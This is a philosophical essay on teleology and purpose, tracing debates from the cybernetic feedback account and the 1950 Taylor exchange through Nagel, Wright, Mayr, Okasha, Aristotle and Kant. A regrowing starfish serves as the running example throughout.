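Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that teleology lost credibility mainly because people defined it to imply final causes, which come later than their effects. They consider it unfortunate that scientists discarded the concept of purpose when they rejected such causes. They propose to bring purpose back without taking up questions about causes, because purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final".

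Nahas finds this very odd and considers three readings. The paper may only be contrasting one-way causation with the circular causation found in feedback. It may mean that talk of purposes describes behaviour without explaining it. Or it may mean that causes belong to the study of an object's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour, so asking how a purpose could work backwards in time confuses the two. Nahas thinks the last reading is most likely.

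Whichever reading is right, feedback answers the objection from time. The torpedo turns because of where the target is now, not because of the explosion to come, so each correction has an ordinary earlier cause. But this answer relies on causes. If the error controls the torpedo, the torpedo would have turned differently had the error been different, which is a causal claim. So teleological behaviour, as the paper defines it, is not independent of causality after all. The feedback account also does not supply a final cause in Aristotle's sense, because the present error fully explains each correction without reference to the end.

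### The exchange of 1950

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed three successive papers debating the definition. Richard Taylor, who thought it made no sense to say that anything is "up to" an acid, opened the debate with a series of objections in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He points out that by the definition in the paper he criticizes, a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. He also notes that the paper never defines "correlation", so he takes the word in its ordinary sense of some mutual relation between things. In that sense, even a stone that rolls off a cliff has a goal, because it ends in a definite spatial relation to the beach, and so do the hands of a clock, because they point to twelve as the day ends.

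Taylor also doubted that we can identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run might end when it explodes, runs out of fuel or comes to rest on the seabed. We call the explosion its goal, presumably because we know what people want torpedoes to do. His other main objection, which Nahas traces to earlier debates among psychologists, applies when the goal is supposed to be an object in the surroundings. A person can look for something that isn't there, and then no signals from the goal can guide her.

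In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation that Richard Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. As Nahas reports, they insisted that purpose must be recognisable from the nature of the act, not from speculation about the structure of whatever performs it. Suppose a car follows a man down a street, turning when he turns and speeding up when he runs. By their standard, an observer should analyse the chase in the same way whether a driver or a machine with sensors is steering. They also widened the definition of purposeful behaviour to include passive things, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel.

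The car example supports part of their view, because the man can predict the car's next turn, and decide which way to jump, without knowing what is steering it. But the example doesn't help us decide whose purpose this is. If there is a driver, the purpose is hers, and it would be strange to credit the car with a second one. The chase also doesn't show what the purpose is. A driver who wants to run the man down, a bodyguard and a detective might all follow the same route until the last few metres.

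In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he should have said what he meant by purpose. He explained purpose in terms of desire and belief. Roughly, someone acts purposefully if she wants something and believes that what she is doing will help bring it about. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also noted that the cybernetic thesis was more than thirty years old. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had already reviewed virtually the same idea, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

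Perry himself was doubtful about it. According to Nahas, he distinguished adjustments that maintain an equilibrium, as a thermostat does, from those that create a new one, as in growth, and those made in advance. He allowed that it might be useful to call all of these purposive. But he thought that none of them happens *in order to* produce its result, and that the phrase applies only where there is something like learning, in which an animal tries various actions and keeps the one that works. A starfish regrowing an arm is making an adjustment of the second kind. It doesn't try out different ways of doing so, so Perry would accept that it is growing an arm but reject the purpose clause.

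Not all of Taylor's objections succeed. He was right about still objects, but this does little damage because the definition of behaviour was deliberately broad. His point about correlation is much more damaging to "purposeful" than to "teleological", which requires feedback. The stone ends up on the beach, but nothing brings it back if the wind blows it sideways. Rosenblueth and Wiener weakened their position by counting the compass and the weighted wheel as purposeful, since almost anything that settles down would then have a purpose. Feedback alone does not answer the objections about human purposes and missing goals. Taylor's alternative does, but it excludes the torpedo and the starfish by definition. It explains what a human purpose is, but anyone who thinks that a turtle can literally come ashore to lay her eggs, without any thought of eggs, will want to know why every purpose has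 to be like a human one.

### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Other writers tried to say more exactly which kind of self-correction matters. Two well-known attempts were Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Sommerhoff's idea was to look at what the system would have done in other circumstances, and to ask whether its responses would have suited those circumstances too. A single success could be luck. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out Nagel's version of the two traditional marks of a goal-directed system:

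- **Plasticity:** the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points.
- **Persistence:** within limits, the system adjusts its behaviour when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

The standard example is the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, which brings the proportion back to that level. The proportion can start too high or too low and still return, which is plasticity, and it recovers after each drink, which is persistence.

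Regrowth in starfish is plastic, since it can start from a stump near the disc, halfway along the arm or near the tip. To test persistence directly, one could cut a half-grown arm again and see whether growth resumes. But a marble in a bowl also shows both plasticity and persistence. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if nudged. Hardly anyone would say that the marble is *trying* to get to the bottom, or even that it rolls there for the sake of being there. Nagel saw that if every system of this kind counted as goal-directed, nearly all processes would, and the concept would be superfluous.

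### The thermostat and the marble

The likeness between a marble and a feedback device can be exact. Take a room at 10°C with a thermostat set to 20°C. Most household thermostats simply switch the heating on and off, but let this one give more heat the larger the gap, so that every ten minutes the room makes up half of what is missing. The gap goes from 10 degrees to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Now take a wide bowl full of syrup and hold a marble 10 cm from the centre. Near the bottom of a bowl the pull towards the centre is roughly proportional to the distance, and the syrup is thick enough to stop the marble from rolling past. When we let go, the marble covers the same fraction of the remaining distance in every interval. With syrup of the right thickness it is 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 cm from the centre. The thermostat and the marble obey the same equation:

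eₙ₊₁ = ½ eₙ.

An observer who sees only the two columns of numbers can't tell which belongs to the thermostat. Disturbing the two systems doesn't distinguish them either. If someone opens a window and the room loses an extra 2 degrees in every interval, the gap follows eₙ₊₁ = ½ eₙ + 2 and settles at 4 degrees, because half of 4, plus 2, is 4. If a steady current in the syrup carries the marble outwards by 2 cm in every interval, the marble settles 4 cm from the centre. A thermostat that keeps a running total of past errors could close the gap completely, which this marble could not do. But the feedback definition was supposed to include devices like the simple thermostat.

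Rosenblueth and colleagues could have distinguished the heater from the marble by their sources of energy, since the heater has a power supply and the marble has only the energy it got from being lifted. They gave up this option in their 1950 reply by accepting that passive things can have purposes. It wasn't a very good option anyway, because putting a battery-powered magnet under a pendulum doesn't make the pendulum any more goal-directed.

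Nagel instead required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal", which means that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble's variables fail this test because, in a given bowl, its distance from the centre determines the pull on it. The room's temperature and heating pass, since no law of nature prevents a heater from running at full power, at half power or not at all in a room at 15°C. They go together only because someone has wired them together, and an electrician could have wired the heater to come on when the room was hot.

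This seems to capture something about the thermostat that its path leaves out, but it is surprisingly hard to state as a general condition, and Bedau argues that every version fails. If a system needs only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets the condition, because gravity and temperature are independent. But the pendulum has not acquired a goal. If the system needs two independent forces that *restore* the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still meets the condition. If those two forces must also work in coordination, the condition excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

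Another version requires the forces that disturb the system to be independent of those that restore it. That excludes most genuine cases, since a system that is working properly matches each disturbance with an equal and opposite response. Nagel therefore added an exception for any match that the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. The spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed while the governor is connected, but the two can vary independently once it is disconnected. Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl also passes this test, because if the bowl shatters, the marble's displacement no longer produces a matching force.

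Nagel's defenders could answer that disconnecting the thermostat leaves a heater that we can set to any power we like, whereas shattering the bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. But we could make the bowl out of rubber. By bending it, we could give a marble 5 cm from the centre a strong pull, a weak pull or, if we turned the bowl inside out, a push away from the centre. The shape of the bowl then plays the same part as the wiring of the thermostat. The independence condition excludes the marble only if we hold the shape fixed and let the wiring vary, and it is hard to see what would justify that.

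Making the causal chain longer, more complicated and less direct doesn't give the pendulum a goal. Bedau imagines a series of additions to it, ending with a mechanism that changes its length according to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

The starfish passes the independence condition fairly easily. No law of physics makes cells in a short stump divide faster than cells in a long one, so if the rate of growth depends on how much is missing, the animal's own organisation must be responsible. But so many other things also pass the condition that passing it does not prove much.

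The marble example also affects how we should read the growth curves. An arm's growth could slow near its normal length because of feedback, or because the arm is using up a limited supply of some substance at a rate proportional to what is left. A second cut might distinguish these explanations. Growth should speed up again if feedback controls it, but not if the supply is running out, unless the cut itself releases more of the substance.

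### When the goal is missing

Nahas reports that in 1918, before the exchange of 1950, Perry discussed the case of someone who looks for something that isn't there. Perry's example is a person hunting for a pin. She isn't hunting for any particular pin, and she can go on hunting even if there is no pin in the room. Perry compared her search to a lock, and finding a pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed. Nahas observes that the goal is then no longer an object that anyone can point to, and we have to infer some tendency inside her from her behaviour.

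Treating goals as states rather than objects solves part of the problem, since her goal can be the state of having a pin. But it does not explain what makes this her goal when nothing in the room sends a signal and the state never comes about. The natural answer is that she *would* pick up a pin if she saw one, just as a torpedo circling in an empty sea would turn towards a ship if one appeared. This answer works well for torpedoes but less well for a student who is looking for the largest prime number. No such number exists, so there is no possible situation in which the student finds it and stops. We know what she is looking for because we know what she thinks, as Taylor would have expected.

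The complete arm of a regrowing starfish doesn't exist, so it can't send signals any more than the missing pin can. But in the model described at the beginning, the far end of the arm forms early and new tissue fills the space behind it, so the mismatch between tip and stump could take the missing arm's place. If that mismatch drives growth and growth reduces it, this is negative feedback, and everything it needs exists. However, closing a gap between two neighbouring pieces of tissue is a much more modest goal than forming a whole starfish. Anyone who wants the whole form to be the goal has to find it somewhere in the animal. Ernst Mayr's genetic program and theories of inner representation both offer a place for it, but both require looking inside the system, which the definition of 1943 was meant to avoid.

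### When there are too many goals

A cat chasing a mouse is getting nearer to the mouse, to its next meal and perhaps to the kitchen door. Any of the three could be its goal, given the path it takes, so we have to change the situation to tell them apart. For example, we could let the mouse run away from the kitchen. If the cat follows the mouse, the door wasn't the goal.

Russell's report about overturned starfish describes an experiment of this kind, although he didn't present it as one. A starfish on its back seems to be trying to turn over. But if it stops when someone gives it an object to cling to, its goal may be better described as having something to grip than as being the right way up. The two ordinarily go together, so watching alone wouldn't have shown which was the goal.

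Regrowth could have at least five goals: closing the gap between tip and stump, reaching the normal length, restoring the animal's symmetry, feeding better, and leaving more offspring. Experiments could help to rule some out. If a starfish with plenty of food within reach of its other arms regrows the missing one at the same rate as a starfish with little food, then the process isn't correcting a lack of food. But feeding could still be part of what the new arm is *for*. The sentence "The starfish is growing a new arm in order to feed" might then be true as a statement about what the arm is for and false as a statement about what the process is correcting, and the feedback account covers only the second sense.

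Faulty systems make the difficulty worse. If a thermostat's sensor reads 5 degrees too low, a thermostat set to 20°C will hold the room at 25°C, persistently and from any starting point. Judged by behaviour alone, its goal is 25°C and nothing is wrong with it. Bedau objects that any account relying only on persistence and plasticity gives every defective system the wrong goal. The same problem arises with the two starfish stumps that healed over and grew nothing. They failed if their goal was to grow a normal arm, but if a stump's goal is whatever state it settles into, they succeeded, and no stump could ever fail to reach its goal.

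Bedau gives good reasons against saying that the goal is whichever of these states interests us. If it were, there would have been no goals before there were people, and undiscovered species would have none now. Someone might also care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl, but the marble would still not be aiming at anything.

### Death as an end state

Every starfish dies, whether of hunger, predation or disease, and from any starting condition. If plasticity means only that many routes lead to the same state, then dying is highly plastic. Dying can even look persistent, since an animal that escapes one danger will later die of something else.

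The feedback account has a reasonable answer to this. When a starfish escapes a predator, it moves further from death, and its body then heals any injuries rather than moving it closer again. Death is where the process ends, but the difference between the animal's current state and death doesn't control what it does. So persistence has to mean that the system corrects its deviations, not merely that the deviations don't last.

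This answer explains why death is not a living animal's goal, but it doesn't cover what happens after death. A dead mammal's body cools towards room temperature, and the gap shrinks much as it does in the thermostat example. If someone warms the body, it cools again. In this respect it is like the marble in a bowl, which the independence condition could not exclude. So the account may still imply that a dead animal has room temperature as its goal.

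Bedau thinks value is missing from these systems. A marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone or anything. If a creature had the same marble and bowl inside it and used them to keep its balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would move exactly as before. The benefit must go to something that can be better or worse off in its own right. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but it isn't good for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool would disappear without it. A corpse gains nothing by cooling to room temperature, and a starfish gains nothing by dying, so neither outcome is a goal. This is close to Aristotle's remark that only what is best has a claim to be an end.

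The proposal sorts the easy cases correctly but has trouble with some others. A thermostat that keeps heating an abandoned house benefits nobody, yet it seems just as goal-directed as it was when people lived there. Regrowth can also be useless. A starfish might put energy into a new arm for months and then die before the arm is long enough to use. Most people would still say it had been growing the arm in order to restore its form. If value makes that true, the value must have something to do with what regrown arms usually do for starfish, or have done for them in the past, because this arm was of no use to this starfish.

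## Purpose explained by selection, programs and inner representations

Earlier starfish presumably did benefit from the arms they regrew. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account of purpose that can use this fact, because it concerns why a process occurs and not the path it follows. According to Wright, S does B for the sake of G if two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
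2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

A marble in a bowl meets the first condition, since rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. But it rolls because gravity pulls it down the slope, and the result of the rolling doesn't help explain why it rolls. Likewise, the Moon's pull on the sea makes tides, but that isn't why the Moon pulls on the sea. The turtle is different if turtles come ashore today because coming ashore got their ancestors' eggs laid in warm sand.

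### How past causes can meet the second condition

Natural selection can satisfy the second condition with past causes alone, though the condition may seem to need the future to act on the present. Suppose that half the starfish in an ancestral population could regrow a lost arm, and that offspring resembled their parents in this respect. Suppose also that the regrowers fed better with a full set of arms, and so left 11 surviving offspring for every 10 that the others left. After n generations there would be 1.1ⁿ regrowers for every other starfish. After 50 generations the ratio would be about 117 to 1, and more than 99 per cent of the population would be regrowers. If regrowing arms had not affected the number of surviving offspring, the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1. Regrowth is common in generation 50 because regrown arms helped starfish in earlier generations, now dead, to feed and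 leave more offspring.

Selection may explain less than it seems to. If a conductor admits only singers who can sight-read, her auditions explain why the whole choir can sight-read, but not why any particular singer can. Likewise, selection might explain why nearly all starfish regrow their arms, but not why a particular starfish does. However, the singers would have existed without the auditions, whereas a starfish exists, with the genes it has, only because its ancestors survived, and some of them probably survived because they regrew an arm.

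On this account, the purpose clause also becomes a historical hypothesis. Regrowth might be a by-product of the way starfish grow, and selection might never have favoured it for restoring arms. "In order to restore its form" would then be false, even though nobody could tell by watching the arm grow.

Learning can meet the second condition within one lifetime. A rat presses a lever because pressing it has produced food before. This is close to what Perry required for "in order to", but it doesn't guarantee that the rat wants the food. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a test by the psychologist Dickinson. Experimenters teach a rat to press for food, then make that food unappealing to it. If the rat still presses, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit, not a goal-directed action. Wright's conditions still seem to hold, since the rat presses because pressing used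 to produce food.

Wright's account fits some human purposes badly. The student's search for the largest prime number fails the first condition, because no search tends to find a number that doesn't exist. She searches because she believes that searching might find it. A single formula for both the student and the starfish would therefore have to mention beliefs in her case but not in the starfish's.

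### Selected effects, and whose they are

Wright's two conditions also let in some cases they shouldn't. Suppose a loose floorboard wobbles so badly that it frightens off every carpenter who comes to fix it. The wobbling keeps carpenters away, and it continues because it keeps them away. But nobody would say that the board wobbles *in order to* keep them away.

One remedy is to require a history of selection, in which some variants left more copies than others because of what they did. This excludes floorboards, which don't leave copies. The resulting selected-effect account defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the work since Wright's 1973 article as refining Wright's idea, though he notes that many of the writers would not describe it that way. In 1999, the philosopher Buller reported a consensus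 that natural selection explains biological function using "only efficient causation", according to a passage that The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* quotes in order to criticise it.

Some philosophers regard this as a defect. *Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation* objects that Nagel and Wright save teleology only by turning it into a kind of efficient causality. Every cause in the story of the regrowers is indeed an efficient cause, but the explanation fails unless it includes what the new arms did for the animals that had them. If a final cause is just an end that we offer as an explanation, the selected-effect account keeps it. The account gives up the idea of an end as an extra force alongside the cells and signals, but biologists seem to lose nothing by that.

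Wright's account doesn't require a mind or any awareness of the end, or even that the end belong to the organism whose behavior serves it. Okasha describes an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, which makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow the ant, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climbing tends to get the ant eaten, and it occurs because it has that effect, since flukes that caused it left more offspring. Wright's conditions therefore seem to imply that the ant climbs for the sake of being eaten. If that is a purpose at all, it is surely the fluke's. So a purpose clause can be true of what an animal does without the purpose being the animal's, even though the animal is the subject of the sentence.

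### A starfish without ancestors

Suppose atoms in a rock pool come together by coincidence to form an exact duplicate of a living starfish. A crab tears off one of the duplicate's arms, and the duplicate grows a new one. Wright's first condition holds, because the growth tends to restore the animal's form. But the duplicate regrows the arm because of how its atoms happened to come together, which no earlier starfish influenced. So on the selected-effect account, it does not regrow the arm in order to restore its form, although an ordinary starfish going through the same changes does.

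This is hard to accept, since learning which animal was the duplicate wouldn't change a biologist's predictions about how either arm would grow. A defender can reply that history often matters in this way. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote works just as well in a shop as the original but is still a forgery. The comparison helps only if having a purpose is more like being genuine money than like being able to digest a mussel, which the duplicate can do, and people who disagree about the duplicate will probably disagree about that too.

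The problem also arises in ordinary evolution. The first animal with a mutation that let it regrow an arm had no ancestors that had benefited from regrowing arms. By this standard, its regrowth had no purpose, but that of its remote descendants does, and no particular generation was the first to have regrowth with a purpose. That seems acceptable, since most things in evolution happen gradually, but it means that some purpose clauses about ancient animals are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

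### An arm that comes out malformed

Suppose a starfish regrows an arm with no working tube feet. The selected-effect account can explain why this is a failure, because selection favoured regrowth for producing working arms, and this regrowth didn't produce one. The two stumps that healed over and grew nothing failed in the same sense.

The malformed arm can have a function of its own, too. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* discusses things that get their functions from the devices that produce them. She considers it important that such a device, working in abnormal conditions, may produce something that lacks the normal structure and can't do what it is for. Similarly, the malformed arm is still *for* walking and feeding, although the starfish can't use it for either.

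If a genetic defect makes every arm that one starfish regrows come out malformed, then its regrowth doesn't, in Wright's word, "tend" to restore its form. So when we say that the process has failed, we have to mean that regrowth tended to restore form in its ancestors. But if the defect spread to the whole species and lasted for millions of years, we would eventually stop saying that the growth was for making working arms, and start treating it as a leftover.

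### Mayr's programs

The selected-effect account locates the purpose in the past. It doesn't identify anything in the starfish *now* that makes a complete arm the goal of its growth. Mayr thought he could identify such a thing. He took over "teleonomic", Pittendrigh's term from his discussion of the turtle, and narrowed it. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, applies it only to a process that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. For Mayr, the goal is therefore coded in the program and does not lie in the future. Since the program is a material thing that exists before the process starts, nothing has to act backwards in time.

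Mayr distinguished goals from endpoints. Hot iron stops cooling when it has no more heat to lose, and a falling stone stops when it hits the ground, but both processes only follow natural laws. He called such processes *teleomatic*, and a marble in a bowl and a cooling corpse would be two more examples. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone's fall is so predictable that we could equally call the stone "programmed" to fall. Mayr replied that, by this reasoning, a stone that kills someone in the mountains was programmed to kill a person. He thought a program is defined by the highly specific goal it codes for, not by predictability, because natural laws produce only very general endpoints.

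He also recognised several kinds of program. A *closed* program has all its instructions in the DNA, as he thought most insect instincts do. An *open* program can incorporate experience. A gosling, for example, hatches ready to follow something but has to learn what to follow. A *somatic* program is built into the body during development, like the one in a male turkey's nervous system that controls his display to a hen. Mayr suggested that each stage of an embryo's development serves as a somatic program for the next. Regrowth in starfish might work like this if the tip of the new arm helps to position everything behind it.

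It is unclear whether the accidental duplicate has a program on Mayr's account. He writes that every program is the result of natural selection, which would mean that the duplicate has none. But he also writes that the origin of a program is "quite irrelevant for its definition", and in that case the duplicate would have one, because its DNA is exactly the same as an ordinary starfish's. The second statement fits his aim better, because he wanted the program to explain what is happening in the animal now.

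According to Okasha, one of Nagel's several objections was that the knee reflex is programmed, but we wouldn't ordinarily call it goal-directed. Mayr responded to worries about reflexes by dividing them. He said the eyelid's reflex really is for protecting the eye, whereas the knee jerk seems to be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sounds a heart makes. He may be wrong about the knee, since physiologists generally think that reflexes of this type help to steady posture. More importantly, his division changes the criterion. Both reflexes depend on nerves that grew under the same genetic influences, so Mayr is distinguishing them by their usefulness to the animal, which means that selection, not the program, determines which reflex has a goal.

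Nagel's main objection was that we can't observe programs. We can tell that a process is goal-directed without seeing any program, so he thought our judgement must rest on the behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but the atomic number is still what makes it gold. Okasha's reply seems right, and Mayr says that we infer programs from what organisms do. But if behaviour were our only evidence, an inferred program couldn't help us choose between goals that fit the behaviour equally well. For example, we couldn't use it to decide whether a regrowing starfish was programmed to restore its form or only to close a gap between two pieces of tissue. We would need independent evidence of what the program contains.

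Okasha's more serious doubt is whether genetic programs exist at all. Genes contribute to everything that Mayr considered goal-directed, but which genes are active often depends on triggers in the environment. This is awkward for Mayr because he thought that a program *initiates* the process, and that this mattered more than the feedback that keeps it on course. The cells at a starfish's stump had the same DNA before the cut, when they weren't regrowing anything, so the DNA alone can't have started the growth. Mayr could fairly answer that computer programs also wait for input, but then the program no longer initiates the process by itself, and it is less obvious why it should count as the controller and the cut and the nerves should not.

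On Mayr's account too, a purpose clause need not imply a mind. He avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when explaining what animals and plants do, and regarded "goal-directed" as purely descriptive. Nahas thinks this leaves out the most important thing, because a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. On that view purpose clauses do imply agency, although the agent may be any organism pursuing its way of life. The example of the fluke in the ant gives this view some support, since we naturally want to know whose purpose the climbing serves. But we can answer that it serves the fluke's purpose without treating the fluke as an agent in any further sense, if we mean only that selection favoured the climbing because it helped flukes to reproduce.

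### The plankton and the light

Wright argued that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. His example was freshwater plankton that swim deeper or shallower during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the light around them fairly constant, so he took constant light to be the *goal* of the behaviour. But he thought its *function* was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

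Okasha corrects the biology in the plankton example but keeps the conclusion. Light is the main cue, but the benefit is probably something that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators. If someone turns on a bright lamp at midnight over a tank with no predators, the plankton will presumably still swim down. "They are swimming down in order to avoid predators" is then true if it gives the function of the behaviour, but false if it describes what the behaviour is tracking.

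Wright also allowed the function to be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha is less convinced by this. If a behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to a benefit, selection favours both reaching the goal and getting the benefit. We can then call either one the function, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. The plankton may even be an example. If their predators hunt by sight, dim light hides the plankton, so staying in dim light is itself part of what selection favoured.

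When a starfish regrows an arm, restoring its form may help it feed better and so leave more offspring. If so, selection favoured regrowth for all three effects, and there is no need to decide which one is *the* function.

Some things have functions but no goals. We can say what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve, because antlers are not a process or an activity. So correctly saying what a part is for does not attribute a goal to anything, let alone agency.

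### Wanting as the core case

Andrew Woodfield took nearly the opposite view in his 1976 book *Teleology*. According to Okasha, Woodfield thought our core concept of a goal involves *wanting* to achieve something, and that we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

This would explain why people disagree about the sentence "The starfish is growing a new arm in order to restore its form, but it does not want anything." Hearers will find it contradictory if they have the core concept in mind, but acceptable if they are thinking of the broader one. For Woodfield, a purpose clause implies a mind in its core use and only a resemblance to a mind in its extended use.

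Nagel objected that goal-directed processes often involve nothing that resembles a belief or desire. He regarded a tadpole's development into a frog as a clear case of a goal-directed process. But if anything in the tadpole represents the future frog, it is perhaps some complicated part of its genetic material, and Nagel could find no useful sense in which that is like a belief or desire. Okasha thinks Nagel's objection is strong, but adds that Woodfield may still be right that talk of goals in biology involves some anthropomorphism.

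The regrowing starfish is a little more like someone who wants something than Nagel's objection suggests. If a mismatch between tip and stump drives the growth, it works much like thirst, which drives a person to drink until she is no longer thirsty. But a thirsty person can decide to wait, or look for water in one place because she believes it is there, and nothing in the stump does anything similar. Woodfield's account doesn't settle how much likeness is enough to make the purpose clause true, so two people could agree about every cell in the arm and still disagree about whether it is.

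### An inner representation of the end

Okasha suggests keeping part of Mayr's idea but dropping the genetic program. Perhaps goal-directed processes share an inner state that *represents* the goal and helps to bring it about. In the simplest case, the system compares this state with its actual condition and changes its condition to match. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists already explain much of what brains do by representations the person is unaware of.

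This proposal can explain how behavior is directed at a goal that doesn't exist. A salmon can try to return to the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, because a representation of the stream guides it, not a signal from the stream. Likewise, the student can represent a largest prime number although there isn't one. Human purposes need no separate explanation, since conscious thoughts about a goal are one kind of representation. Okasha sees this as an advantage over Mayr's account, which can't easily explain why deliberate human actions count as goal-directed.

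Appealing to inner representations also helps with the faulty thermostat. If the position of the dial represents 20°C, then a room at 25°C is a failure, however steadily the thermostat keeps it there. Nothing in a bowl represents the bottom to the marble in it. But we need a reason to say that the dial *represents* a temperature rather than just helping to cause one. On one widely held view, a state represents something partly because of what the state is for. For an animal, that usually means the effect for which selection favoured the state. This view would bring back the problem of the duplicate starfish, because inner states with no history would represent nothing.

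The proposal can conflict with the selected-effect account, as the hunting spider *Portia* shows. These spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. They seem to be planning a route, but Okasha reports experiments suggesting that the spider only follows a simple rule about whether it can see horizontal lines. If selection favoured that rule because it leads spiders to their prey, the selected-effect account implies that the spider makes the detour in order to reach its prey. If goals require inner representations, that claim is true only if something in the spider represents the prey, and following the rule doesn't require such a representation.

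Whether anything in the starfish represents a complete arm depends largely on how regrowth works. A stored plan of the whole body might do so, but no such representation is needed if the cells only close gaps between neighbouring pieces of tissue. Okasha notes that to cover development in general, the proposal would probably have to count some states of the genome as representations, which is more controversial than saying that states of a brain represent the world.

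Even a stored plan wouldn't make the restored form the starfish's own goal. Okasha points out that if the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, we can also call this the swallow's goal. But he applies this only to what whole organisms do, not to their internal processes. An immune system may produce cells in order to fight an infection while the patient knows nothing about it and has no such aim. If regrowth is more like an immune response than a migration, it could literally happen in order to restore the starfish's form without that being the starfish's goal.

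## Causes in the parts and ends of the whole

In an immune response, the patient's cells clear the infection and the patient recovers. A similar description might fit regrowth. The efficient causes of a starfish's new arm might all belong to the starfish's parts, since cells divide and move, and signals spread from the nerves. The end would belong to the whole, because these processes lead to a complete starfish. "Cells in the stump are dividing because of signals from the nerves" and "The arm is growing in order to make the starfish whole" could then both be true of one process.

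The proposal is attractive, but "belongs to the whole" needs clarifying. When bricklayers build a house, their end is a whole house, yet the house isn't pursuing anything. The bricklayers' end comes from whoever hired them, but nobody set an end for the cells. The proposal must therefore explain how a whole can be the end of its parts' work when nobody has planned it.

### Ends without deliberation

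According to Johansen's *From Craft to Nature*, early Greek thinkers generally explained ends in nature by a divine intelligence that made the world with a purpose. Aristotle also believed that nature has ends, but he didn't attribute them to a planner. In his view, natural things differ from artefacts because they have a source of change within them. A tree grows by itself, whereas a bed has no tendency to change in so far as it is a bed. Antiphon had argued that a bed's real nature is its wood, because if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. Aristotle answered that human beings do come from human beings, so by the same reasoning the human form is a human being's nature. He could also have cited the starfish, whose stump produces an arm and not just more tissue.

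Aristotle argues by small steps that such things also have ends. He assumes that spiders make webs and swallows make nests without art or deliberation. The next step is to plants, whose leaves shade the fruit and whose roots grow down for nourishment. If we accept that the web is for something although the spider didn't deliberate, it is hard to deny that the leaves are for something too. But the argument can also be run in reverse. Someone who is sure that leaves have no purposes can conclude that webs have none either, or that spiders deliberate after all.

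He also argues that natural processes, unlike chance events, lead to the same result unless something interferes. This regularity can rule out chance, but it doesn't establish a purpose, as the example of rivers always ending in the sea showed.

Aristotle says it would be absurd to deny that a purpose is present just because we don't see the agent deliberating, since even craft doesn't involve deliberation ("Art does not deliberate"). Sattler and Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, call this claim about craft puzzling, because some craftsmen obviously need to deliberate. They explain that Aristotle is answering an imagined objection that nature can't be like craft because craftsmen deliberate and nature doesn't. Perhaps he was thinking of complete mastery. A practised potter centres the clay without considering how, but she still presses it for the sake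 of the pot.

The potter does want a pot, however. Broadie (2009), in *Nature and craft in Aristotelian teleology*, describes a once common objection that it makes no sense to say one thing happens so that another will unless thoughts, desires or conscious purposes connect the two. The potter example shows that we can act for an end without thinking about the means, but not that there can be an end nobody wants. To show that, Aristotle has to rely on his examples of the spiders and the leaves, which his opponents will dispute.

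Aristotle says the best illustration of nature is a doctor doctoring himself. But earlier in the same book, he points out that a man who cures himself doesn't know medicine *because* he is the patient; he just happens to be both doctor and patient. A starfish is a better illustration, since its ability to heal is part of being a starfish.

### Kant's tree and watch

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant started from the same comparison with craft but was more cautious about it. He thought the idea of a purpose comes from making things. A potter's idea of a pot guides her hands, so that idea is one of the pot's causes. Nobody's idea guides the growth of a tree, so Kant asked how a tree can be a purpose as well as a product of nature.

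His answer was that an organism is both cause and effect of itself, and he gave three ways this is true of a tree. It comes from a tree of the same species and produces others. It makes itself grow by taking in outside material and turning it into its own. Its parts also depend on one another, since the tree produces its leaves and dies if it keeps losing them. He added that when an organism loses a part, the other parts may make up for the loss, which fits the starfish well.

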